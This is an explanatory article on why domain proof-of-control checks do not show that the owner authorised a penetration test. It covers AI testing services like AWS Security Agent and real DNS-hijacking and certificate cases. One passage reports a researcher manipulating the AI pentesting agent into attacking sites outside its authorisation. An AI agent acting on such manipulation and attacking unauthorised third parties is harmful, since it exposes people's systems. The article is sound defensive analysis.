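# Proof of control and permission to test: why intruders and insiders without a mandate pass

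## What does a proof-of-control check show?

In a penetration test, the owner of a computer system has someone attack it to find its weak points before a hostile attacker does. Human specialists used to do this work, and AI agents now do some of it on request. From the outside, a test looks much like a crime, because both involve probing for a flaw, exploiting it and recording what lay behind it. So whoever runs the test has to establish beforehand whether the owner wants it.

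Suppose a user asks an AI agent to test shop.example.com and to confirm each weakness by exploiting it. The user says the site is theirs and offers to prove it by putting any code the agent chooses on the site. Twenty minutes later the code is there. The agent still has to work out what this shows about the user.

Such a code usually goes in one of two places. One is a TXT record, a short free-form note in the Domain Name System (DNS), which holds public records about names such as example.com and maps them to the addresses of machines. The other is the web root, the directory from which a web server publishes files at addresses under the site's own name. Anyone can read what is in either place, but only someone with technical control of the domain or the server should be able to write there. A challenge that relies on this difference is called a proof-of-control check. Certificate authorities,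 which issue the certificates browsers use to recognise a website, have long relied on such checks, and security-testing services now use them as evidence that a test is welcome.

### From token to verified domain

AWS Security Agent, an autonomous penetration-testing service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), is a good example because AWS has published the rules in some detail. AWS made the service generally available on 31 March 2026 for applications on its own cloud, on rival clouds and on customers' premises (AWS, 2026). It now sells the service as Continuum for penetration testing.

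AWS's *Enable an application domain for penetration testing* describes the steps. The customer enters a domain and picks the DNS or HTTP method, and the service generates a token, a string of characters unique to this request. The customer either adds the token to the domain's DNS as a TXT record or, for the HTTP method, puts it in a file on the web server at an address that AWS has fixed. The customer then presses "Verify", and the service looks up the record or fetches the file. If the token matches the one it issued, the service marks the domain as verified, which it requires before it will attack the domain.

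If Amazon's own DNS service hosts the domain's DNS in the same AWS account, the customer can choose the one-click verification described in AWS's *Enable penetration test*. The agent then writes the record itself, so nobody copies a token. In this case, the check shows that this AWS account can change the domain's records.

*Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, Huque and colleagues, 2026) attributes the strength of the check to the order of events. The service generates an unpredictable token and gives it to one requester for one domain, and the token then appears in that domain's DNS. If the token is long and random enough, coincidence can be ruled out, so the requester must have put it there or got someone else to. The check doesn't depend on secrecy, since anyone can read the token once it is in DNS. The paper is a best-practice draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF),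 which writes the internet's technical standards, and was still work in progress in June 2026.

A proof-of-control check gives evidence of control at one point in time. Sahib and colleagues distinguish one-off validation, after which the customer can delete the record, from persistent validation, where the record stays and the service rechecks it periodically. A record that is still in place months later shows only that nobody has removed it, or that a new owner of the domain has copied it from the old one. They therefore accept persistent validation only where the service ties it to a particular user account. Pensar's *Verifying Domains*, the instructions of a smaller testing service, advises customers to leave the record up permanently. The token for a domain never changes, so any later verification succeeds at once, but passing again on an old record adds almost no evidence. Pensar does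 tie testing to an account, since a person who copies the token still needs access to the customer's workspace to start a test.

### What the check stops, and how far it reaches

A proof-of-control check is good at stopping strangers from testing other people's systems. Without it, anyone with an account could enter the name of a competitor, a hospital or an ex-employer and launch an automated attack on it. The check blocks such a request because a stranger cannot make the token appear. It also keeps the test report out of the wrong hands, which Beagle Security's *Domain verification* gives as one reason for the check, since a test turns up a great deal of sensitive information. A service can also allow limited testing before verification. Snyk's *Verify domain ownership* says that unverified customers can run only a quick, superficial scan of a website's encryption settings, headers and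 cookies, and must verify the domain before running tests that could be mistaken for an attack.

A proof-of-control check does not always stop strangers. IANS's *Researcher Manipulates AWS AI Pentester Beyond Authorized Targets* (July 2026) reports that the researcher Richard Fan manipulated AWS Security Agent's verification so that the agent targeted websites he did not control. That fault lay in how one service carried out the check and can be repaired, but the limits that matter more here remain even when the check works perfectly.

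One can see them in the IETF draft's own account of what might go wrong. The outcome that Sahib and colleagues want to prevent is that a service credits a user with privileges over a domain which the domain's DNS administrator never authorised. They name several classes of hazard that lead there:

- a token that happens to match a record already in the domain;
- a token issued to one user and exploited by another;
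- forged DNS answers, which make a record seem present when it is not;
- administrators' mistakes, such as a record left up by accident;
- confusion over how much of a domain a record covers.

The list does not include someone who has taken over the DNS account and actually places the token there. The closest case in the draft is a user whose access the administrator forgot to revoke, and who can therefore keep passing new checks. In both cases the mechanism works as designed, because the token is fresh, the record is genuine and the requester placed it.

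AWS's other safeguards restrict which systems a test can target. AWS says the network blocks requests to addresses outside those set for the test, and that if it detects an attempt on a third party's system, it ends all tests running in that account. A test of a verified domain doesn't trigger these safeguards, regardless of who requested it.

A customer who verifies example.com with AWS, by DNS record or by file, may then test api.example.com and billing.example.com without another check. This is partly justified for the DNS record, because a person who can edit a domain's records can usually change the names beneath it too. However, an administrator can give someone permission to add records under a single prefix and nothing else. The file is weaker evidence because it shows only that the requester can publish on the server that answers for example.com, and the billing system may run on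 another machine, under another team or at an outside supplier. An earlier version of the IETF draft *Domain Control Validation using DNS* (Sahib, 2025) cautions that the hierarchy of domain names may not match the boundaries of ownership or administrative control. Both that version and the current one note that in a large organisation, the person who deploys one service may have no authority over the domain as a whole. The draft recommends that services publish the scope of their validation so that a DNS administrator can judge what a record will grant. AWS does publish it, which helps if the administrator knows of the request and reads the page before adding the record.

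For systems on a private network, AWS uses a different method that involves hardly any challenge. The service confirms that the domain name resolves to an address in a range reserved for internal networks. The name must match the target's in full, and verifying a domain does not automatically cover its subdomains. A customer can finish the setup while the domain still shows as unreachable, because the agent retries the verification at the start of each run. The evidence of control seems to come mostly from the setup itself, since the customer needs an AWS account with administrative permissions and has to connect the agent to the network.

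### Control, ownership and mandate

Testing services tend to overstate what a passed check shows. Snyk says it "proves that you own the domain and are authorized to run security tests". Aikido's *Domain Verification*, written for customers of its AI penetration tests, also claims that it proves both ownership and authorisation, although another Aikido help page says more precisely that its methods "prove control over DNS or hosting". Pensar's instructions say on a single page that the DNS record proves the customer can add such records, controls the domain and owns it, and that it also serves as "evidence of authorization" if anyone asks later.

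Control, ownership and a mandate are different things, and a person can easily have one without the others. Control is the present technical ability to change a system, however the person got it. Ownership is the legal right to the domain, machine or service, and an organisation usually holds it. A mandate is authority from the owner to commission a security test of stated systems. A proof-of-control check shows only control. Ownership and a mandate have to be inferred, and whether those inferences are sound depends on who the requester is.

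| Requester | Control | Ownership | Mandate | Passes the check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security lead whom the company has told to have the site tested | Sometimes; a colleague may run the DNS | No, the company owns it | Yes | With their own access or a colleague's help |
| Web administrator | Yes | No | Not from the job alone | Yes |
| Intruder | Yes, over the part they have taken | No | No | Yes, if that part includes the DNS or the web root |
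| Outside tester with a signed contract | Usually not | No | Yes, for the systems in the contract | Only if the client places the token |

None of the people in the table owns the site. When a company owns it, the person who submits the token acts on the company's behalf or claims to. The services' wording exactly fits one kind of customer, the sole trader who registered the domain and runs a shop on it, because that person has control, ownership and the right to order a test. In a larger organisation, different people hold these three.

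AWS's argument that the HTTP method proves ownership is flawed. It tells customers, "Only domain owners or authorized web administrators can create routes on a web server." (A route here is an address at which the server answers.) Even if this were true, the file would not prove ownership, because an authorised web administrator need not be the owner. The premise also depends on the word "authorized", which describes how someone came by their access. The service only fetches a file and compares a string, which does not show whether the person who put the file there was authorised.

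A customer can properly pass the check without owning the domain. Pensar offers its HTTP method to people whose applications run under a hosting company's domain, at addresses such as myapp.herokuapp.com. Such a customer controls the application and may have every right to have it tested, but the hosting company owns the domain. The check is right to pass, but it is wrong to say that it "proves ownership".

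AWS is more careful about mandate than the others. Its guidance calls the token "proof of ownership" but also makes customers responsible for having proper authorisation to test every system that the test may affect. AWS therefore observes control and takes the customer's word for authorisation. A person who accepts the AWS customer agreement for a company also declares that they have legal authority to bind it. That declaration concerns a contract for cloud services, which the company may have entered long before anyone thought of a penetration test, so it does not show whether the company wants this one. Some AI companies also look at the requester's identity or employer, which is a different sort of evidence.

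An outside tester is in the opposite position to the administrator, with permission to test but no control of the domain. Security firms work under rules of engagement, which the parties agree on before a test starts. NIST's *Rules of Engagement (ROE)*, from the United States' standards institute, defines these rules as setting the limits of the work and giving the test team authority to carry out defined activities without asking again. The testers don't need to be able to edit the client's DNS under this definition, and a careful client would probably prefer that they couldn't. If the service requires a token, the testers have to ask the client to place it, and whoever manages the domain may take a while to do so.

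An AWS customer who has authorisation to test a system but cannot complete the verification can open a support case and ask for manual verification. The customer must state the business purpose and explain why they are authorised to test that system. Snyk also sends customers to its support staff when the standard methods do not work, though it does not list what they must show. So in AWS's procedure control is not necessary for permission, and a good enough account of the mandate can take the place of control. The instructions do not specify how good the account has to be, or whether anyone at AWS contacts the owner to confirm it. The setup steps, however, do not require customers who can place the token to explain why they may test the system.

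## Why does an intruder pass the check?

An intruder, meaning someone who gained control of all or part of a system without the owner's consent, can often place a token. Placing one therefore doesn't prove that the owner consented, so a service can't safely let everyone who does it skip the explanation.

### The circularity

A service that treats a passed check as a sign of permission reasons roughly as follows:

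1. The requester changed the system when the service asked.
2. Only people whom the owner trusts can change the system.
3. So the owner trusts this requester and probably wants the test.

Step 2 is false after a break-in, because an intruder who compromises a system gains the ability to change it without the owner's trust. The service would receive the same evidence whether the owner granted that ability or the requester stole it.

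The argument is circular because step 2 assumes that the system's access controls work, and an owner orders a penetration test largely to find out whether they do. The service therefore relies on the site's security to decide who may test it. This is least safe for badly protected sites, which most need testing.

The check adds almost no evidence that the person asking for a test isn't an intruder, as the arithmetic below shows. A defender of the check could reply that step 2 only has to be true most of the time, and that control is decent evidence of legitimacy because nearly everyone who can edit a company's DNS is supposed to be able to. That is correct, but it depends on intruders being rare among the people who ask for tests, and they were equally rare before anyone placed a token.

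An insider without a mandate, such as an employee or contractor who has real access but no authority to commission a test, passes because the owner did grant the access. In *Security Considerations Guidelines*, the IETF's guide to writing about security in its standards, Rescorla and Korver (2003) distinguish unauthorised usage of a system from inappropriate usage, in which an authorised user does something the owner does not allow. An intruder's request is unauthorised usage and an insider's is closer to inappropriate usage, but the token looks the same in both cases.

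### Which footholds are enough

Intruders often control only part of a system, called their foothold. Whether they pass the check depends on the foothold and the service's method. Besides the HTTP file and the DNS TXT record, a service can use e-mail, which Sahib and colleagues list among the ways that online services verify domains. The service sends a token to an address connected with the domain, such as webmaster@example.com, and the requester types it back.

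The registrar, which also appears in the table, is the company through which the owner registered the domain. Its settings determine which DNS servers answer for the domain.

| Foothold | HTTP file | DNS TXT record | E-mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write access to the web root | Yes; the token is one more file | No; files on the web server do not change the DNS | No; they do not give access to the mail |
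| Account at the DNS provider | Yes; DNS records decide which web server the name leads to | Yes; the token is one more record | Yes, for addresses at the domain; DNS records decide which server receives the mail |
| Account at the registrar | Yes; it decides which DNS servers count | Yes, for the same reason | Yes, for addresses at the domain |
| Mailbox at the domain | No | No | Yes, if the service writes to that address |
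| Network position in front of the web server | Yes; the intruder can answer in the server's place | Only if the DNS lookups pass the same point and nothing authenticates them | Only if the mail passes the same point and the intruder can read it |

A "no" means that the foothold alone is not enough to pass the check. An intruder can sometimes use one foothold to get another, for instance if someone has left a DNS password on the web server.

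The DNS account is the most useful account for an intruder to control after the registrar account. Schwittmann, Wander and Weis (2019) explain in *Domain Impersonation is Feasible* that the HTTP and e-mail checks both begin with a DNS lookup to locate the web server or the mail server. An intruder who controls the answer can send the check to their own machine. Write access to the web root gives much less control, but it is enough to pass the HTTP check, which is very common. Cimaszewski, Birge-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically-Secured Domain Validation*, examined 90 days of logs from a large certificate authority, covering some 400 million domains. About 68% of the domains used the HTTP method and 31% used DNS. The mix may well be different for testing services.

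An intruder sometimes needs even less than the whole web root. Barnes, Hoffman-Andrews and colleagues (2019), in *Automatic Certificate Management Environment (ACME)*, the standard for automated domain validation, warn that if ordinary users of a server can write to the directory that the check reads, any of them can pass the check for the whole hostname. They also warn that if a website redirects every request for an unknown page to another domain, and the checking service follows redirects, whoever runs the other domain can answer the challenge.

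Hosting companies and content delivery networks, which serve websites from their own machines, hold the network position in the last row as part of their legitimate business. Barnes and colleagues accept that an owner who has outsourced the DNS or the website cannot prevent the hosting provider from tampering with it. They write that, for the outside world, "the zone or website provided by the hosting provider is the real thing."

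The e-mail method shows that the requester can read something at the domain, whereas a file or a record shows that they can write. Schwittmann and colleagues point out that this makes the token a secret, so someone who only eavesdrops on the mail can pass. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, the rules that certificate authorities and browser makers agree on, forbid the last remaining e-mail methods for domains from 15 March 2028. Google's *HTTPS certificate industry phasing out less secure domain validation methods* groups e-mail with phone calls and physical mail as weaker signals. They are weaker evidence of control, but a phone call can reach someone at the company whom an intruder on the web server cannot impersonate.

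Requiring both a file and a DNS record would stop an intruder with the narrowest foothold, access to the web root alone, but one who controls the DNS account could still pass both checks. It would also delay honest customers in companies where one team runs the website and another runs the DNS. Intruders pass when their foothold includes whatever the service checks.

### Ten thousand invented requests

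An example with invented numbers shows how much a passed check should change a service's assessment of a requester. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests for tests. Of these, 9,000 come from people with a mandate, 200 from unmandated insiders, 50 from intruders with a foothold and 750 from strangers who control nothing. Suppose also that each group passes at the rate shown.

| Requester | Requests | Share of requests | Pass rate | Expected passes | Share of passes |
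|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandated | 9,000 | 90% | 98% | 8,820 | 97.3% |
| Unmandated insider | 200 | 2% | 98% | 196 | 2.2% |
| Intruder with a foothold | 50 | 0.5% | 95% | 47.5 | 0.52% |
| Stranger | 750 | 7.5% | 0.1% | 0.75 | 0.01% |
| Total | 10,000 | 100% | | 9,064.25 | 100% |

The check nearly eliminates strangers, who fall from 7.5% of requests to about 0.01% of passes. Intruders stay near 0.5% and insiders without a mandate near 2%. Both shares rise slightly because almost no strangers remain in the total.

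The likelihood ratio explains the difference. It measures how much more often one kind of requester passes a check than another kind does:

likelihood ratio = pass rate of mandated requesters ÷ pass rate of the other group

The ratio is 98% ÷ 0.1%, or 980, for strangers, 98% ÷ 95%, or about 1.03, for intruders, and exactly 1 for unmandated insiders. A pass multiplies the odds before the check by this ratio. The odds that a request comes from a mandated person rather than a stranger rise from 12 to 1 (9,000 to 750) to 11,760 to 1. The odds that it comes from a mandated person rather than an intruder rise from 180 to 1 to about 186 to 1, and the odds that it comes from a mandated person rather than an unmandated insider stay at 45 to 1.

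In the example, about 936 requests fail the check, and 749 of them (80%) come from strangers. Most of the others, 180, come from mandated requesters who could not place the token, perhaps because they are outside testers whose client was slow to help. Only two or three intruders fail, so a service that rejects everyone who fails will turn away far more legitimate customers than intruders.

The conclusion depends little on the invented numbers. If half of the intruders had the wrong foothold for the method, their pass rate would be 50%, the ratio would be about 2 and their share of passes would fall to 0.28%, a small improvement compared with a ratio of 980. If the service attracted 500 intruders instead of 50, and correspondingly fewer mandated requesters, intruders would make up about 5% of requests and about 5% of passes, because a ratio near 1 leaves a group's share roughly unchanged.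 If a service knows little about who its requesters are, the check will therefore add little to what it knows about the intruders and insiders who pass.

In the example, 97.3% of the people who pass have a mandate. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a wrongly granted test does, given that an intruder already controls part of the target.

### Which attackers ACME stops

Certificate authorities use the same kind of challenge, and the designers of ACME wrote down which attackers they meant to stop. In ACME, a requester's software signs its messages to the certificate authority with a private key, and the matching public key identifies the account. Barnes and colleagues distinguish the ACME channel, which carries requests for certificates, from the validation channel, which the authority uses to look for the file or the DNS record.

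Someone who intercepts the ACME channel might hold back the owner's request, send the same request from their own account and pass the authority's challenge on to the owner. When the owner placed the token, the authority would credit it to the interceptor. ACME prevents this by tying the response to the public key of the account that made the request, so a response the owner made for their own account cannot approve a request from anyone else's.

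The same tie stops someone who can only watch the validation channel, because a correct response that they copy and replay is valid only for the owner's account.

ACME has no such defence against someone who can alter what the authority sees on the validation channel. Barnes and colleagues state that this attacker "can subvert the ACME process" by making an ordinary request from their own account and supplying the right response. They recommend measures that make it harder for an attacker to gain this ability. In the forum thread *Security measures during initial validation*, someone replying on behalf of Let's Encrypt, a large certificate authority, told researchers that ACME had never guaranteed protection against such an attacker.

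The protocol also does not stop an intruder on the server itself. Barnes and colleagues say that a malicious actor who has compromised a server used for validation can obtain certificates through ACME. Hijackers have also obtained certificates by taking over a domain's DNS. The ACME standard starts from the Internet threat model of Rescorla and Korver, which assumes that the machines at either end of a connection are uncompromised and that the attacker controls nearly everything between them. Rescorla and Korver consider it "extraordinarily difficult" to protect against an attack once one of those machines is compromised, and they say that a threat model exists partly to rule some threats out of scope. In a later draft for the IETF, Arkko argues that a threat model limited to communications security is becoming outdated.

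The assumption is easier to defend for certificates than for penetration tests. A domain-validated certificate binds a key to a domain name. Barnes and colleagues note that the certificate authority need only verify effective control of the domain, not the requester's real-world identity. If an intruder controls the domain, the certificate is still accurate in this narrow sense, even though the owner would not want it issued.

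The ACME standard begins with a broader aim. According to its abstract, browsers' users trust certificate authorities to verify that an applicant "legitimately represents" a domain. Its security goals replace legitimacy with control, requiring that only an entity that controls an identifier, such as a domain name, can get an authorisation for it. The "authorization" that results from passing an ACME challenge concerns certificates for that name and has nothing to do with attacks on the machines behind it.

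A testing service that reuses the ACME challenge needs it to show that the owner wants someone to attack the system, which is a much larger claim than control. ACME's security analysis does not support that claim. Even for certificates, Barnes and colleagues list other checks that an authority might need to make before issuing one, such as whether the name is high-value or a known phishing domain.

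### Why hardening does not help

Schwittmann and colleagues obtained certificates from 15 authorities, which covered 96% of the market, and found at least one weakness in every authority's checks. Certificate authorities have since adopted stronger defences, which testing services could copy. These defences are worth having, but they mostly stop people who lack control from pretending to have it.

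Longer tokens would not stop an intruder, who has no need to guess the token because the service provides it. ACME already requires at least 128 bits of randomness in a token, which allows about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values. This rules out a lucky guess and stops a requester from getting the authority to issue a token that the owner has answered before.

An attacker can sometimes corrupt internet routing so that traffic for the target goes to them instead. Such attacks often affect only part of the internet, so a service can look for them by comparing what it sees from several locations. The CA/Browser Forum has required certificate authorities to do this since 15 March 2025. Cimaszewski and colleagues regard the improvement as only heuristic, since an attacker with enough reach can still deceive every location. The comparison also doesn't stop an intruder who is on the real server, because the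 file is there and every location finds it.

DNSSEC attaches cryptographic signatures to DNS records so that a service can reject a forged answer. Since 15 March 2026, certificate authorities have had to validate these signatures when they check control of a domain. This largely prevents forgery, but only for signed domains, and Cimaszewski and colleagues found signatures on only about 6% of the domains in their logs. DNS providers also commonly sign whatever the account holder enters, so a record that an intruder adds through the owner's account gets a valid signature.

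Certificate authorities may currently rely on a passed domain check for 200 days. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and to 10 days in March 2029. More frequent checks shorten the time an intruder can keep using an old pass after the owner has removed them. They don't stop an intruder who is still inside, because that intruder can pass the check as often as the service requires it.

In the most ambitious proposal, by Cimaszewski and colleagues, the owner publishes a policy in the domain's CAA records, the DNS records that list which certificate authorities may issue certificates for it. The policy requires cryptographically secure checks and can also specify an account or public key that the requester must hold. The authority fetches the policy through authenticated DNS and refuses the certificate if it cannot do so. An authority that does not support the scheme must also refuse, so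 an attacker cannot avoid the policy by applying to a less strict one.

The researchers used Tamarin, a tool for proving properties of protocols, to model an adversary who can read and change any message on the network. They also tried several network attacks on their own test domain, and an authority that validated DNSSEC and enforced the policy refused the certificate every time. But their threat model excludes attackers who take direct control of the web server or the DNS server, such as by using stolen DNS-provider credentials. The proof has a similar exception, since it shows that an account the authority accepts is the legitimate owner's unless the owner has revealed the domain's DNSSEC key.

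If the scheme's policy names the owner's account, an intruder who holds only the web root can no longer get a certificate just by placing a file, because they would also need the account's key. A testing service could build an equivalent check. It would provide a link to an arrangement the owner made earlier, perhaps before the break-in, which a fresh token cannot do. An insider without a mandate who works with the company's account every day would still pass.

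An intruder with the DNS account can get round this by changing the policy. Cimaszewski and colleagues deliberately left that route open so that owners who lose their keys can recover. An owner who has lost the named credentials can publish new ones in the DNS, and an owner who has lost the DNSSEC key can go to the provider and replace the record used to authenticate it. They had seen the problems with HTTP Public Key Pinning, an earlier scheme in which browsers remembered a site's keys and refused any others. A mistake in changing the keys could cut visitors off from the site, and the scheme fell out of use. Letting owners recover through the DNS avoids that failure.

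## Have intruders passed such checks in practice?

Intruders have passed proof-of-control checks many times, at certificate authorities and at Google. Most of the evidence concerns certificates, because the major browser makers trust only authorities that record new certificates in public logs. If an intruder gets a certificate for someone else's domain, anyone can find the domain name and the date in a log years later.

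Requests for security tests leave no such public record. Only the testing service can look up who passed its check, so the rate at which intruders misuse these services is unknown. The certificate cases are still relevant because the challenge is much the same. But a certificate helps an intruder read other people's traffic, and someone who wants that may have no use for a penetration test. The figure of 50 intruders among 10,000 requests in the earlier example therefore remains invented.

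### The DNS hijackings of 2018 and 2019

*DNSpionage Campaign Targets Middle East* (2018), a report by Cisco's security research group Talos, gives the most precise timings. Attackers could change the DNS records of public bodies in Lebanon and the United Arab Emirates and of a Lebanese airline. They pointed the names of mail servers and of a VPN, which staff use to reach internal systems from outside, to their own machine. They also obtained a Let's Encrypt certificate for each name so that visitors would see no security warning.

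| System whose name the attackers redirected | Certificate created (2018, GMT) | Redirection | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE police, VPN | 13 September, 05:37 | 13 September, 06:39 | 62 minutes |
| UAE telecommunications regulator, mail | 15 September, 06:15 | 15 September, 07:17 | 62 minutes |
| UAE police college, mail | 24 September, 05:41 | 24 September, no time given | Unknown |
| Lebanese finance ministry, webmail | 6 November, 05:07 | 6 November, 06:19 | 72 minutes |
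| Middle East Airlines, mail | 6 November, 10:35 | 14 November, 11:58 | 8 days |

Let's Encrypt issues a certificate only after the requester passes its check, so the attackers must have had enough control to pass it before the redirections that Talos recorded. Talos does not say which challenge they chose. Because they controlled the DNS records, they could have passed with either a file or a TXT record.

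The airline's certificate covered 11 names across three domains. Talos took this as a sign that the attackers had been active in the airline's systems and had learned which names they would need. A service that asked the requester to list the airline's servers might well have received a good answer.

Talos found the redirections because the attackers' machine had an address linked to malware that Talos was already investigating. Talos did not know whether the attackers had gained anything from the redirections. Krebs on Security (2019), the site of the journalist Brian Krebs, later credited Talos with the stronger claim that the attackers had stolen e-mail and login credentials. Whether or not they did, the certificates show that the attackers passed the check.

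Two Talos researchers, Mercer and Rascagneres (2019), later reported that the attackers changed the records by logging in to the DNS management system with a DNS administrator's stolen credentials. The researchers counted more than 25 redirections over two years, in more than ten countries. The security firm Mandiant treats the cases Talos first published as part of a larger wave. Its report, now on Google Cloud's website, describes three ways attackers manipulated DNS records.

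Adamitis, Maynor and colleagues (2019), also at Talos, reported a separate campaign that they named Sea Turtle and attributed with high confidence to a state-sponsored group. The campaign compromised at least 40 organisations in 13 countries, probably starting in January 2017 and continuing into 2019. The main targets included foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and energy companies. To reach them, the attackers first broke into companies that the targets depended on, including registrars, internet providers and one registry, an organisation that keeps the master list of names under an ending such as .com. An intruder inside a registrar can change the DNS records of its customers' domains, so an organisation can lose control of its domain even if nobody has stolen its staff's passwords.

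In a typical Sea Turtle hijack, the attackers changed which DNS servers answered for the target's domain and kept the change in place for between a couple of minutes and a couple of days. They then obtained a certificate from a different authority than the owner's, such as Let's Encrypt or Comodo if the owner used DigiCert. An authority that has never dealt with the owner has little to compare the request with, and the same is true of a testing service when a new customer signs up. Once inside a network, the attackers also stole the organisation's own certificates, so they didn't have to pass a check to get those.

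Cisco Talos' *Sea Turtle Keeps on Swimming* describes how the group attacked further victims after the first report became public, again obtaining certificates from a different provider.

In January 2019, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) responded with an emergency directive to federal civilian agencies, *Mitigate DNS Infrastructure Tampering*. The directive says that the tampering had affected several agencies' domains. It gave agencies ten business days to audit their DNS records and, for accounts that could edit those records, to change the passwords and add a second login factor. CISA also began sending agencies the newly logged certificates for their domains.

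An agency can only use such a list if it knows which certificates its own people requested. CISA warned that a large organisation may have no single office that knows this, and strongly recommended that the teams running each service watch the logs for their own domain names. So even the owner may need time to find out whether a request was authorised. CISA closed the directive in January 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). According to HSToday's *CISA Retires Ten Emergency Directives*, the agency considered the directive's objectives achieved and its requirements out of date.

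Ordinary criminals have used the method too. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack in which criminals compromised a bank's DNS provider, controlled 36 of the bank's domains and got Let's Encrypt certificates for them. For five hours they collected transactions, sent customers to fake login pages and infected customers' computers.

### A search through four years of records

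Investigators usually learn of such hijacks after finding a break-in some other way. Akiwate, Sommese and colleagues, in *Retroactive Identification of Targeted DNS Infrastructure Hijacking* (2022), tried to find them from the outside, using data from January 2017 to March 2021. They reasoned that an attacker who wants to imitate a mail server has to run a machine somewhere with a valid certificate for its name, and that regular scans of the internet will sometimes pick that machine up. They proceeded in four steps:

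1. From weekly scans, they mapped which machines had presented certificates for each of more than 22 million domains. About 96.5% of the domains had a stable pattern, and only 0.13% had a machine that appeared briefly and vanished within three months.
2. They kept the cases where the brief machine was in a different network and a different country from the usual ones. It also had to hold a trusted certificate for a sensitive name, such as one containing "mail" or "vpn", or else stand out against a year of otherwise unchanged records. This left 8,143 domains.
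3. They compared these with certificate logs and with records of past DNS answers. They found 1,256 domains worth examining by hand and judged 28 of them hijacked.
4. They looked for other domains that had led to the same attackers' machines or DNS servers, and found 13 more.

The researchers found 41 hijacked domains in total, most of them belonging to governments. Another 24 looked like targets, but they found no suspicious new certificates for them, so those cases are not evidence that anyone passed a check.

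These 41 domains should not be added to the Talos counts. They include domains belonging to all five organisations in the table above, and for 33 of them the attackers' addresses matched those in earlier reports of Sea Turtle. Of the remaining eight, four are Kyrgyz domains that partly match findings by the security firm Kaspersky, and four have no independent confirmation.

On 20 December 2020, someone changed the DNS servers that answered for the Kyrgyz foreign ministry's domain. The next day, Let's Encrypt issued a certificate for the ministry's mail server, and on 22 December a scan found that certificate on a machine in Russia. The redirection lasted until 12 January 2021. It sent people who tried to read their mail to a copy of the login page, with a valid certificate, that the attackers had set up to collect passwords.

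Most hijacks were harder to see. For 51% of the hijacked domains, the DNS data showed the redirection on one day at most. More than half of the malicious certificates appeared in only one weekly scan each.

The researchers identified suspicious certificates for 40 of the 41 domains, 28 from Let's Encrypt and 12 from Comodo. The certificate authorities had revoked only four, and the researchers infer that most victims noticed the hijack only after the certificate had expired, if at all. The count supports this inference less than it appears to, because Let's Encrypt did not publish the kind of revocation list that the researchers used, so they could not tell whether it had revoked any of its 28. The four must then be among Comodo's 12, which would mean that a third of the certificates they could check had been revoked.

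Akiwate and colleagues call their total a lower bound, "perhaps a severe one", because they discarded every doubtful case and weekly scans miss a lot. Their method looks for new machines in foreign networks, so it would not detect an intruder who breaks into the real web server and puts a token there, a case that matters for testing services. The second step would also exclude an attacker who rents a machine in the victim's own country.

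### The interception of jabber.ru

In the jabber.ru case, the attacker seems not to have needed the DNS account or access to the server to get certificates. Jabber.ru is a Russian chat service whose servers were hosted in Germany by Hetzner and Linode. ValdikSS (2023), in *Encrypted traffic interception on Hetzner and Linode targeting the largest Russian XMPP (Jabber) messaging service*, reports that someone had put a proxy, a machine that relays traffic, between the users and the servers. The attacker had also obtained several certificates from Let's Encrypt, which let the proxy decrypt the users' connections. ValdikSS found no sign that anyone had broken into the servers.

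This is the network position from the table of footholds, which is enough to pass the HTTP check.

The interception came to light because one of the attacker's certificates expired and the attacker did not replace it. By then it had probably gone on for at least 90 days, and possibly for six months, according to *On the jabber.ru MITM attack*, a post by Snikket, a project that makes similar chat software. Public certificate logs help a domain owner detect such an attack only if the owner watches them.

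Nobody has established who the attacker was. Snikket lists law enforcement or a compromise of both hosting companies as possibilities. *Mitigating the Hetzner/Linode XMPP.ru MitM interception incident* describes the German state as the likely organiser, perhaps with other states, but leaves other explanations open. If the police were behind it, the interception may have been lawful. But the people who ran jabber.ru had not agreed to it, so a certificate authority would have been wrong to take the passed check as a sign of their consent.

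### Names left pointing at someone else's machine

An intruder can sometimes pass a control check without breaking in. Suppose a company rents a cloud server for a campaign and points promo.example.com at its address. After the campaign, the company gives up the server but forgets to delete the DNS record, and the cloud provider assigns the address to another customer. The new customer can then pass the HTTP check for promo.example.com by publishing a token on their own server, because the name still leads there. *Cloud Strife* (Borgolte et al., 2018) described this problem. The new customer counts as an intruder here because the company never agreed to let them control the name, even if they got the address by chance.

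The same can happen to a domain's DNS servers. Akiwate and colleagues mention domains that rely on a DNS server whose name has expired. Whoever registers the expired name can influence the answers for every domain that still relies on it, which may be enough to pass a DNS check as well as an HTTP one. Akiwate's thesis, *Identifying DNS Infrastructure Hijacks using Large Scale Measurements*, found that long-standing practices in running the DNS had exposed nearly half a million domains to hijacking over nine years, though attackers may never have interfered with most of them.

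Online merchants have reported a related problem in a forum thread, *How to handle unknown person added as website owner on Google Search Console?* One merchant had connected the "www" form of their address to their Shopify store, but not the bare domain. The merchant believes a stranger attached the bare domain to a different Shopify store, put Google's verification code on that store's page and so became a verified owner of the domain. Other merchants in the thread describe similar experiences. These are users' own accounts and diagnoses, so they are weaker evidence than a certificate log, but the mechanism is plausible on any platform where many customers share the same servers.

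### False owners in Google Search Console

Google Search Console shows website owners how their site appears in Google's search results and lets them change some settings. Google accepts several proofs of ownership, including a file on the web server and a record in the DNS. The file matters here because the intruders in these cases had much less access than the DNS hijackers did.

Many flaws that let attackers put malicious code on a website also let them create files on its server, including the file Google asks for as proof of ownership, according to CIO's *Website hackers hijack Google webmaster tools to prolong infections*. One webmaster found more than a hundred "verified owners" in their console. The security firm Sucuri found another who had received about 30 notices of new owners in a single day.

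The intruders mostly wanted search traffic. They filled hacked sites with spam pages and used Search Console to get more traffic from them. web.dev's *Fix the Japanese keyword hack*, a guide to one common type of hack, says that the hackers create pages of Japanese text that earn money from shops selling fake brand goods. They typically add themselves as owners so that they can change settings such as the site's target country or its sitemap, the list of pages it offers to search engines. Verified owners can also read Google's warnings that the site has been hacked, and they can remove the real owners so that those people stop receiving the warnings.

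The practice came to light because Google e-mails a site's existing owners when someone new verifies it. Each message includes a code, and Sucuri searched Google's help forum for posts that quoted it. Most of the posts were about hacked sites. This is good evidence that intruders pass the check, but we can't use it to estimate how often, since people who recognise the new owner have little reason to ask about the message.

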